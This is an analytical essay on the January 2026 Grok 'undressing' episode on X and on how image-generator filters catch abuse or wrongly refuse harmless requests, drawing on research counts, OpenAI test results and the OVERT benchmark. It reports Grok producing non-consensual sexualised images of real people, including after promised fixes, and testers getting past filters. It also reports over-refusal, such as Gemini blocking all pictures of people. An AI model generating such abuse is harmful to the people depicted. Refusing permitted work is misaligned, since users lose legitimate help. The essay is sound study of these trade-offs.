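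On January 3 Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as people who uploaded it. He was applying the policy of relying on users in the middle of a crisis, and the requests kept coming. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that the British research group collected 1,625 requests for abusive images in a single hour on January 7. It's hard to say how much a credible threat would have achieved, because Musk's covered only illegal content, and a picture of a stranger in a bikini is legal in many places. He also seemed delighted with the tool. Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory posts about Grok that he wrote or reshared on January 7 and 8.

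On January 9, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, which, as Nolan (2026) reported, shut out the vast majority of users. The separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

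The block was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account no longer responded to most requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. TechSpot, citing The Verge, reported that people in Britain could still digitally undress women through X's own apps and websites. Matthews (2026) reports that Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, uploaded a photo to Grok's website and asked for a bikini, and Grok added one.

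Reporters kept finding such images for months. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes how nine Reuters journalists ran dozens of prompts after the new limits. In private sessions, Grok made sexualised pictures even when the journalists had said that the person didn't consent, according to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026). In April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real women that users had posted on X in the previous month. In June, WIRED went through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos, many of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The material disappeared after WIRED asked about it.

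But researchers also told WIRED that they had seen fewer "undress" images of real people since January, and users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about tighter filters, which suggests that the filters were blocking some requests. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued over the episode in November 2026, alleging that the company had weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users.

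### What the counts measured

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which extrapolates to about 3 million. The sampling error on the 65% is unlikely to exceed one percentage point. The estimate for images that appeared to sexualise children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. These extrapolate to about 23,000, with a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

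The definition of a sexualised image makes a much bigger difference. It included any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so a picture of the woman who wants to see herself in a red swimsuit would count, as would the one of Musk in a bikini. The Center didn't examine the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell how many of the people had consented, how many didn't exist, or how many photos had been sexual to begin with. We therefore don't know what share of the 3 million sexualised images were abusive.

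Other counts were higher or lower. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked some of the results by hand, and conservatively estimated the share at 41%, or 1.8 million images. TechSpot reported another researcher's estimate of 85%.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) comes closer to the question of consent. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1, without selecting for content. An AI model classified 53% as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to somebody else's post, which is about 93% of all mentions.

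That 93% doesn't apply directly to image requests, because people also use Grok to check facts and settle arguments, and Bouchaud estimated only that at least a quarter of the mentions asked for a picture. But the most common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini", which suggests that few of them came from women who wanted to see themselves in swimwear. AI Forensics notes that simple, direct requests were enough to get such pictures.

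None of these groups sampled images from before the editing feature, so nobody knows whether the feature raised the share that were sexualised. The evidence on volume is much better. Even if the share had stayed the same, a fourteenfold rise in images would have meant a fourteenfold rise in sexualised ones.

The counts are also of images, while the claim that most users are harmless is about people. Bouchaud's sample allows a rough estimate of the number of people, since about 10,600 of its images showed people in minimal attire. If only half of those images were abusive and each abusive user had made ten, there would be 530 abusive users, or about 6% of the 8,500 people who had asked for pictures. If each had made only two, there would be 2,650, or 31%. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 1.0% of adults admitted ever having made a sexual deepfake. That survey covered only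 videos and the general population, which explains some of the difference. Still, the share on Grok could be as low as 1% only if very few people had made a very large number of abusive images each.

### The fall in January

By January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled from Grok's account showed people in minimal attire, down from about half two weeks earlier. This is a rough natural experiment, since the company changed the tool and the pictures changed within days. But there was no comparison group, and the company changed more than one thing.

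X announced its block on undressing people on January 14, after most of the measured fall had happened, so the fall can't simply be attributed to the block. X may have tightened its filters before the announcement, and AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had installed some safeguards.

The paywall is the obvious alternative. Verified users, meaning those with a paid subscription in most cases, made 22% of the images before January 9 and virtually all of them afterwards. Perhaps subscribers had always behaved better, and the share fell only because everyone else had gone. The figures make this unlikely. If v is the share of subscribers' images that showed minimal attire before the paywall, and u the share for everyone else, then

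0.22 × v + 0.78 × u = 0.53

The paywall could explain the whole fall by changing who could ask only if v had been below 10% all along and u had been at least 65%. Other users would then have been more than six times as likely as subscribers to get such a picture, on the same platform during the same craze. That is possible, but nothing in the reports suggests so large a difference. What subscribers asked for, or what Grok would make for them, probably changed too.

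Filters are the most likely explanation, though there are others. Crazes fade by themselves. By January 13 governments were investigating, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and newspapers around the world were calling the practice abuse, which may have embarrassed some people into stopping. CIR suggests that a paywall also discourages abuse because users have to give billing details, which makes them traceable. That could have deterred new subscribers, but existing ones had mostly given X their details before the craze began.

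The paywall matters more for the number of images showing people in minimal attire than for their share of all images. If subscribers went on making as many images as before and hardly anyone new subscribed, there would be 22 images after the paywall for every 100 before it. The number showing people in minimal attire would fall from 53 to about two, a drop of 96%. The paywall would account for a large part of that drop even if subscribers had behaved exactly like everyone else. But it would also have stopped 78% of the harmless images, so it is a very crude limit.

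AI Forensics measured finished pictures, so its figures don't show how many people made requests that failed. A man whose request fails may be just as willing to humiliate his colleague as he was the week before, but he isn't an abusive user in the sense that matters to her, because there is no picture. The figures also cover only public posts on X. Grok's own site still allowed much more explicit images, and some people may have gone there instead.

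In a later measurement, covering February 19 to March 27, Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of the public conversations in which Grok made an image ended in a non-consensual intimate image. Comparing this 3% with the earlier 53% would exaggerate the improvement, because they counted only conversations in which the user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person, Grok made it, and a human annotator confirmed the case. A picture of someone in ordinary swimwear would usually not have counted. Fontana and colleagues have no earlier sample of their own and state that they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

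Of the 19,998 users who asked for images, 839 (4.2%) had made at least one of the abusive ones. Of these, 170 users made 56% of the abusive images, and nine accounts made a fifth. The other 669 users appear only once, although some may have made more that the sample missed. Blocking the nine accounts would have helped noticeably, but a check for repeated abuse in this sample could not have caught most of the abusive users.

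### Opportunity

Criminologists have long argued that crime depends on opportunity as well as character. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979 that a typical crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to prevent it. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to commit it stays the same. Ronald Clarke, who worked at the British Home Office, turned this idea into a method called situational crime prevention. The method is to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, or to remove provocations and excuses, rather than to try to improve people.

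West Germany accidentally tested this idea in 1980, when it began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. The fines made anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse easy to notice. Pat Mayhew, Clarke and David Elliott reported in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989) that thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Thieves could still avoid notice by bringing a helmet, but evidently most weren't determined enough to do so.

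X did roughly the opposite for sexual deepfakes. As Fontana and colleagues explain, someone who wanted to spread a fake nude used to have to find a tool, obtain and upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, they could do all of this with one public reply. Each of the old steps had given people a chance to lose interest or reconsider.

Grok also increased the reward for abuse by posting the fake picture under the woman's own photo, where she and her followers would see it, whereas a fake nude from a nudify site stays on the user's computer until he sends it to somebody. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Other users then asked in the comments for sexual or degrading versions, and Grok made those too. A private editing tool would have made the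 ballerina pictures without a public thread where strangers could ask for more.

Users could learn what to type from other people's requests and use those requests as an excuse for their own. More than half of the requests that CIR collected used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were near-identical. CIR searched by keyword, which makes requests look more repetitive than they are, but copying is to be expected when every successful prompt is public. Because the platform's owner was posting bikini pictures as a joke, people could easily tell themselves that theirs were jokes too.

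The evidence on risk fits the theory less well. Requests on X were public and attached to an account, which should have made people more careful than they would be on a nudify site. CIR had expected to find many new accounts opened to avoid consequences, but only six of the 20 heaviest users had joined in 2025. The others may have relied on pseudonyms, or they may not have thought they were doing anything punishable, in which case Musk's warning about illegal content would have meant little to them.

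Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. A video takes more work than a picture, and nobody knows how many images nudify sites make in private, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, the technology for undressing people in photos had existed for years, and Grok made it easier to use and gave the images an audience.

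Defenders of open tools could answer that X didn't make anyone worse and only revealed how many people already wanted such pictures. That may be true, and it would be a reason to blame the people who wanted them. But whether a man acts on a passing wish matters a great deal to the woman in the photo.

### Warnings and friction

If many abusive users act on impulse, a small obstacle might stop some of them without the tool refusing their requests. The best evidence comes from research on other kinds of online abuse.

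Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and colleagues set up decoy websites and advertised them to young men in Australia. One site claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. Men who clicked on the advertisement either went straight to the entry page or first saw a warning, for instance that the police might be able to trace people who view illegal material. Another trial, reported in *Warning Messages to Prevent Illegal Sharing of Sexual Images* (2022), used a decoy that promised free pornography to men who uploaded sexual pictures of women. In both trials, the researchers chose at random who saw a warning, and a clearly smaller share of the warned men than of the others continued, although many warned men still did.

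The trial with uploads is fairly similar to image generators, because it concerned pictures of women who might not have consented. But the men had little attachment to a site they had just seen advertised. Someone who wants a nude of a particular colleague might be harder to deter.

From 2022, the pornography site Pornhub showed British users a warning and a chatbot offering help when they searched for terms associated with child abuse. Researchers at the same university found that in about four in five sessions with a single warning, the user didn't search for such material again. The study had no control group, and some of these users may have gone to another site, so the warning's real effect was probably smaller.

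In an experiment, Twitter (now X) asked some randomly chosen users to reconsider before they posted a reply that looked offensive. According to *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022), people cancelled 9% of those replies and revised 22%. Overall, users who got the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who didn't. If a warning on an image generator worked no better, it would leave nearly all of the abuse in place.

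Even a weak warning can be worth having, because it costs harmless users so little. Suppose a warning stops one abusive request in ten and bothers a harmless user only a twentieth as much as a refusal. By the same reasoning as for refusals, it does more good than harm when

p × 0.1 × h > (1 − p) × 0.05 × b

The harm h, relative to b, then needs to be only half as large as it would for a refusal that always worked. This makes warnings attractive for ambiguous requests. If a service asked "Is this a photo of you, or has this person agreed?" before making a swimsuit picture, the woman with the holiday photo would lose two seconds. The man with his colleague's photo could lie, but he could no longer say that it hadn't occurred to him to ask her. A warning would be far too weak for a request to undress a classmate, which is almost certainly abusive.

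### Harmless users of which tool

If OpenAI removed ChatGPT's filters, abuse would very likely rise, but perhaps not nearly as fast as it did with Grok on X. ChatGPT shows its pictures only to the user, so people wouldn't see others' abuse and copy it, and victims wouldn't be watching. People would also have to save a photo and upload it. CIR points out that ChatGPT and Google's image tool have been "far less visibly abused at scale" and credits basic safeguards. That may well be right, but abuse in a private tool is less visible however common it is.

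The episode does suggest limits that don't require a filter to guess anyone's intentions. X could have let people use one-click editing only on pictures they had posted themselves, asked the poster for permission, or shown the result only to the person who requested it. None of these rules would take anything away from the woman with the red swimsuit, though friends who put silly hats on each other's photos would lose a little. A man could still save his colleague's photo and upload it as his own, but that would take more effort than typing a reply.

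Design also affects what share of a filter's blocks are mistaken. The imaginary filter that catches 95% of abusive requests and flags 1% of harmless ones was right in only 8.7% of its blocks when one request in 1,000 was abusive. At the 3% that Fontana and colleagues measured on Grok, it would be right about 75% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because their 3% leaves out abusive requests that Grok's existing limits had stopped. The complaint that filters mostly block harmless people is therefore weak for Grok on X, though it is strong for a service that few abusers use.

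Mostaque's 99 percent could still have been true of X throughout. AI Forensics puts the platform's audience at more than 500 million. Even if all 3 million sexualised images had been abusive and each had come from a different person, those people would have been about 0.6% of X's users. Presumably, more than 99% of users weren't making abusive images in the quiet days before Christmas either.

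## How filters and refusals work, what they miss and what they wrongly block

The basic safeguards that CIR credited with keeping visible abuse on ChatGPT low are mostly filters. OpenAI has published a fair amount about the forbidden images its filters miss, but less about the harmless requests they block. Outside researchers have tested for both mistakes, though on systems that are now old.

### One request through three checks

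Suppose a nurse at a breast clinic uploads a clothed photo of herself to ChatGPT and asks for a leaflet picture that shows her bare-chested, feeling her left breast for lumps. A man could upload his colleague's photo and type the same words.

In the system that OpenAI described in September 2026, a language model checks the text first. A filter for forbidden words might have blocked the nurse's request because it contained "breast". A language model can also use the words "leaflet" and "lumps" to interpret the request, so it should wrongly refuse fewer nurses, but it can't check whether the clinic exists. If a company accepts every stated medical purpose, it will accept the man's too, and if it ignores stated purposes, it will refuse the nurse.

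If the text passes, a second model examines it together with the photo. To do this well, it must correctly judge, for example, whether the photo shows a real person and whether that person is an adult. In March 2025 OpenAI took the program it then used to answer these two questions and tested it on nearly 4,000 pictures. The program recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children but only 77.6% of the realistic pictures of adults. One in five of the pictures it labelled as realistic children showed something else, presumably often a young-looking adult. The test included slightly more children than adults, so on a service where most uploaded photos show adults, an even larger share of those labels would probably be wrong.

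Even when this check gets the nurse's age right, it can't establish whose photo she has uploaded. She could hold her passport up to the camera, but most people would think it absurd to require that for a picture in a leaflet.

The second model also checks the finished picture, but the nurse's leaflet illustration and the man's fake nude of his colleague could look identical.

Filters sometimes misread what they are given, as when they take an adult for a child. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes. Other mistakes happen because the request leaves out a fact the filter needs, such as whether a woman consented to being depicted. A more capable model can guess better from the surrounding conversation, but when there are no clues, the company can only choose between the risk of blocking a legitimate request and the risk of allowing a harmful one.

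### How often unsafe images get through

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. It reported that users would have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst, one of the version's two models, and 1.41% with Flare, the other. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Sunburst responded to most of the prompts (77.0%) with a safe picture, and the filters blocked another 21.9%. For sexual prompts, the filters blocked 89.1% and Sunburst produced a safe picture for only 10.4%. The remaining 0.52% led to an unsafe image, compared with 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages would fit a test of 193 sexual prompts with one, two and four failures, so even the apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is weak evidence of progress. Both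 new models did worst in a category that combines violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where 2.86% of prompts led to an unsafe image for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, while nearly all the people who use OpenAI's image tools want something harmless. People make 4 billion images a week with those tools. If 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests were abusive and the filters missed 1.09% of these, about 440 unsafe images a week would reach users, compared with about 44 million if the 1.09% rate applied to every image.

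The figure of 440 holds only if real abusive requests are as hard to catch as OpenAI's test prompts. Many are probably easier to catch, since people on Grok often asked directly for what they wanted. But the test counts each prompt once, and a determined person can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once. A low rate per prompt is therefore much more reassuring when the company also stops accounts that keep trying.

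The choice of test prompts also affects the results. In April 2026 OpenAI tested Images 2.0 on a different set of hard prompts, and 27 of 3,112 images, or 0.87%, were unsafe and would have got past the filters. In September the rate for the same version was almost twice as high. Harder prompts are a more likely explanation than worse filters.

The September results also contain no rate of wrongful refusals. A system that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0% for unsafe images shown. OpenAI measured wrongful refusals in 2025 but gave no rate for them in its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, so the low rates of unsafe images may have come with few or many refusals of harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the company released Images 2.6, which has its own system card, in November 2026, so the September rates describe the previous version.

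Testers still found ways past leading filters in 2026, including ChatGPT's, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

### What another layer costs

Two checks in a row catch more than either would alone. In the April test of Images 2.0, an AI grader decided that 685 of the 3,112 images broke the rules. The check on finished images caught 87.3% of these, the check on prompts caught 77.2%, and at least one of the two caught 96.1%. If the checks made their mistakes independently, with catch rates c₁ and c₂, the combined catch rate would be

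c = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

or 97.1% here. The real figure was slightly lower because the two checks sometimes missed the same images.

Wrongful refusals add up in the same way, because a harmless request has to pass every check. Two independent checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 2%. The checks on Images 2.0 surely also block some of the same harmless requests, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures needed to work out how many.

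OpenAI published test results for the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025. It first tested the generator with only its filters for prompts and finished images. It then added another layer, in which the chatbot could decline to pass a request to the image tool.

| Test prompts | Unsafe outputs, filters only | With chatbot refusals | Wrongful refusals, filters only | With chatbot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
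| From human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On prompts from human testers trying to get past the safeguards, the extra layer cut unsafe outputs by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. For erotic images, wrongful refusals rose proportionally less, from 8.8% to 11.6%, while unsafe outputs fell from 2.9% to 2.1%.

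On realistic prompts, the extra layer made little difference to how often the system missed unsafe images or blocked safe ones. OpenAI drew these prompts from its safety categories, which probably explains why as many as 7% led to unsafe outputs. The rate across everything people make with ChatGPT is probably lower. The prompts were also text only, so the results don't cover edits to photos, where the risk to real people is greatest.

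For text prompts, though, 0.7% is a much better guide than 14.4% to what a harmless user could expect. Defenders of open tools who quote 14.4% as if it applied to everyone make the same mistake as a critic who multiplies 1.09% by 4 billion. Still, the extra layer changed both rates by 0.3 percentage points on realistic prompts. If unsafe requests are rare, the wrongful refusals it added would far outnumber the unsafe images it prevented.

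A generator can also change a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures. OpenAI reported that in the April test, 6.7% of the images from this mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% from the ordinary mode. The filters caught 87.5% of the thinking mode's bad images, a smaller share than in the ordinary mode, perhaps because the obvious ones were already gone. Yet only 0.8% of all the thinking mode's images were unsafe and would have reached the user, about the same as in the ordinary mode. Comparing only the catch rates would therefore make the thinking mode look three times as likely to let unsafe images through.

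With this approach, the nurse might get a drawing of an anonymous torso, which would work well for a leaflet. A painter who asked for wounded soldiers in a battle scene and got resting ones would find the result less useful. The company should at least tell people when it has changed their request, so that they don't blame their own wording.

### The same prompts on five systems

Companies design their own tests, so their results can't show whose filters are better. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same prompts to several systems and counted both the harmful prompts they let through and the harmless ones they blocked.

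The researchers used one of Google's Gemini language models to write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in nine areas including violence, privacy and sexual content. One prompt asks for a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. To avoid prompts that were too tame, they gave each one to another model, Chameleon, eight times and kept those it refused often enough. Gemini then rewrote a sample of the harmless prompts as harmful ones. People who checked 100 prompts in each area agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels. The main comparison used 1,800 harmless and 1,785 harmful prompts.

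The table shows the results for five systems. A harmful prompt counts as handled safely if the system refused it or made a harmless picture. For the ChatGPT website, the researchers entered the prompts by hand and used only 100 in each area.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts about sex refused | Harmful prompts about sex refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
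| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer version | 18.5% | 67.4% | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 82.5% | 36.5% | 100% |

Safer systems generally refused more of the harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and refusal of harmless prompts, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures. They seem to have counted each system several times, once for each broad group of topics. Ranking the five systems by their averages in the table gives a lower correlation, 0.7, and five systems are too few to establish much.

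Many filters score each request by how likely it is to break the rules and block those above a threshold the company chooses. Lowering the threshold stops more abusive requests but also more harmless ones, so some correlation between the two is to be expected. DALL-E 3 may be an example. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the developer version and the website used the same safety mechanisms, but that OpenAI applied stricter rules on the website because it served a broader public. The share of harmful prompts handled safely was 15 percentage points higher on the website, and the share of harmless prompts refused was 33 points higher.

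A better filter can reduce both wrongful refusals and missed harmful prompts. The developer version of DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and handled more harmful ones safely. For prompts about sex, it refused half as many harmless ones as Imagen 3 while refusing 98.5% of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit the language model that filters its prompts. FLUX1.1 Pro relied on checking finished images, which worked for nudity and gore but missed many violations of privacy or copyright. Google could therefore have avoided some of Imagen 3's wrongful refusals without making it less safe.

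A newer filter for child abuse images supports the same conclusion. OpenAI estimated that its November 2026 filter would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct. If the company's estimate is right, the new filter would spare many harmless users from false flags without reducing protection.

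Cheng and colleagues looked for prompts that would provoke refusals, so the percentages in *OVERT* don't measure ordinary refusal rates. A request for a birthday card, for example, would almost certainly have been refused less than 51.7% of the time. The systems are also at least two years old, and OpenAI has since introduced several newer generators. The comparison is more useful as evidence that systems differed on identical prompts than as evidence of how any current service behaves.

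The labels are debatable as well. Among the prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's website and FLUX1.1 Pro refused more of those labelled harmless than of those labelled harmful. In one pair, a system refused the harmless prompt, which described a video game scene where the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted the harmful one, which described smugglers around a map in a dim warehouse. The results are certainly inconsistent, and Cheng and colleagues see them as a serious flaw in the filters. But a picture of smugglers around a map could come from any crime film, so arguably only the refusal was a mistake.

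On average, 5% to 11% of the "harmless" prompts, depending on the system, produced pictures that at least two of three AI judges rated harmful. A few of the refusals that *OVERT* counts as wrongful may therefore have been reasonable.

Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini rephrase harmless prompts more cautiously. On the ChatGPT website, the refusal rate for prompts about sex fell from 36.5% to 7.0%. But only about two thirds of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, and only 44% of those about illegal activities did. An educator who replaces a precise anatomical term with a euphemism might get a picture, but it may not show what the lesson requires.

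### When Google stopped drawing people

The best-known wrongful refusals came from Gemini in February 2024. Users complained that it declined requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. Cheng and colleagues cite this case as an example of excessive caution. Gemini had also produced pictures of racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. On February 22, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

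Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly inappropriate. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. Google brought back images of people in late August, first for paying customers and with limits on realistic pictures of identifiable people.

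For about six months, Google refused every request for a picture of a person, including requests for a cartoon of a postman. The soldiers in the earlier pictures were invented, so the pictures had embarrassed the company more than they had wronged anyone in them. This is a good example for critics who worry that companies refuse too much to protect their own reputations. Supporters of limits can fairly reply that the trouble began partly with how Gemini changed people's requests, which isn't a filter for abuse, and that Google eventually restored the feature.

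### Who gets refused

Wrongful refusals that never make the news are still a nuisance. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the published rules of 14 AI tools for text and images, along with Reddit posts about six tools. Users generally reported that the tools blocked obviously malicious requests. But fiction writers ran into refusals over violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists over ambiguous words, according to the University of Chicago. Many of the complaints concerned text, and Reddit posts can't show how common these refusals were, but they do show which kinds of harmless work can trigger them.

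Users also complained that identical requests had different outcomes. Refusals can look arbitrary even if the filter is perfectly consistent, because the same prompt produces a new picture each time, and one version may show slightly more skin than another.

Explanations were often too general to help, and appeals could be very slow. One user described becoming "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it". A company's refusal rate doesn't include people who have stopped making requests, so it could even fall because the filter's refusals had led illustrators to give up.

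The researchers recommend clearer explanations, warnings instead of some blocks, and more openness about how the filters work, including published lists of banned terms. Publishing the lists is more questionable than the other recommendations because it would help abusers as well as artists.

Large refusal counts don't show how much abuse a company has prevented. Gao and colleagues mention that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American political campaigns before the 2024 election. At the time, OpenAI tried to block every picture of a public figure, so the count presumably includes jokes about candidates as well as attempts to deceive voters.

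Filters are particularly likely to block harmless requests from health educators, who need pictures of the body parts that filters are meant to detect. A teacher preparing a lesson on contraception can't switch to a less sensitive subject. The four systems with substantial filters in *OVERT* refused between 34% and 68% of the harmless prompts about sex, which was well above the average for two of the systems and far above it for Imagen 3.

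Filters can also wrongly block content about sexual minorities when they learn to associate a group's name with abuse or pornography. Lucas Dixon and other Google researchers showed in 2018 how this happens in text filters. Words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the abusive comments used for training, so a filter learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. An image service with a similar flaw could refuse a picture of two women kissing at their wedding but allow the same scene with a bride and groom.

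Training can reduce this kind of error. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes adding invented sentences to the training data for a general moderation filter. In one template, either a group of people, such as Latinos, or an object, such as a black blanket, is called "selfish/foolish/narrow-minded". The filter can learn from such pairs that the insult matters, not just the word "black". With 69,000 such examples, an earlier version's average score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI says the examples reduced the bias only "to some degree". Published measurements of how often image generators wrongly refuse different groups are much scarcer.

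The people whom filters wrongly refuse most often may also be among those who most need protection from abuse. A lesbian couple might resent a filter that blocks their wedding picture and still want it to stop a former classmate from making fake nudes of them.

### Children whom the filter misses more often

Filters can also protect some groups less than others. OpenAI (2026) published detailed results for its new child abuse filter, which flags possible abuse in pictures that aren't on any list of known material. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filter caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the filter was roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of a Black child as abuse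 of a child from another group (38.7% missed, compared with 9.7% to 15.5%).

A gap of more than 20 percentage points is important, even though these figures have two limits. They describe only the filter's main signal, and a company that also compares uploads with known abuse images, or uses another filter, may catch some of the images this one misses. The racial categories are also a crude way to test a program that works from pixels, because they don't measure skin tone or facial features.

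Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should investigate the causes. Other companies don't publish comparable results for their filters, which could be better or worse. It would be unfortunate if customers distrusted only OpenAI because it disclosed a fault.

How a developer builds such a filter affects what it misses. Some filters learn from real abuse images. Because possessing those images can be illegal, others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, the combined method can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or there is no explicit nudity. It could also flag a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath, which shows both a child and bare skin. OpenAI trained its new filter on real cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited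 Children, the American organisation that receives reports of such material.

Newsroom America summarises mixed results from early users of OpenAI's filter. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image generators, confirmed that 72% of the filter's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company might not ban someone even when a flag is correct, and fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags.

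When someone tries to find child abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Further attempts lead to longer restrictions or a report to the authorities. A user wrongly flagged once therefore loses access for a day but keeps the account.

OpenAI could also catch more of the abuse images of Black children by lowering the filter's threshold. That would flag more harmless pictures too, possibly including more family photos of Black children, whose parents would have to explain themselves. Better training data would be fairer, but child abuse images are hard to collect lawfully, and OpenAI depends on other organisations for them.

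## Whether limits on one tool matter when unrestricted tools exist

Even a perfect filter would prevent misuse of only the tool it is built into. If ChatGPT refuses to make a fake nude image of a man's colleague, he can upload her photo to a website built for that purpose. Defenders of open tools therefore object that limits burden only harmless users, because a determined abuser will use another tool.

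The objection combines three claims: that unrestricted tools exist, that abusive users will switch to them, and that all of them will. Unrestricted tools certainly exist, and some abusive users do switch. But limits are useless only if practically everyone does. If a filter catches a share c of the abusive requests, and a share m of those succeed elsewhere, the share of abuse it prevents is

c × (1 − m)

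The imaginary filter with a 95% catch rate would prevent about 48% of attempted abuse if half of it moved to unrestricted tools, and 9.5% if nine tenths did. Even in the second case, if 1 in 1,000 requests were abusive, the filter would do more good than harm as long as a fake nude was more than 105 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Harmless users can switch to unrestricted tools too. If ChatGPT refuses an illustrator's request, she can download an open model, and the easier that is, the less the refusal hinders her. Defenders of open tools therefore can't argue both that switching is effortless and that limits are a heavy burden. But they can fairly reply that abusers are more motivated to switch. The woman who wanted to see herself in a red swimsuit, for example, would probably give up.

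### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI published its research on DALL-E 2, a carefully guarded image generator, on April 13, 2022. Casper and colleagues point out that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open generator, less than five months later, on August 22. OpenAI's filters kept working, but they had no effect on what people did with Stable Diffusion.

People could already make fake nudes before 2022, with Photoshop or specialised programs that had been spreading since 2017. This is probably the best historical evidence for the objection that abusers will always find a way, but later events count against it. If they always did, a more convenient tool should have changed little. Yet *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites an estimate by the security company ActiveFence that online threads about making sexual fakes of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. More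 threads don't necessarily mean more pictures, and interest in all kinds of AI was growing, but the increase suggests that many people had not been using the older tools.

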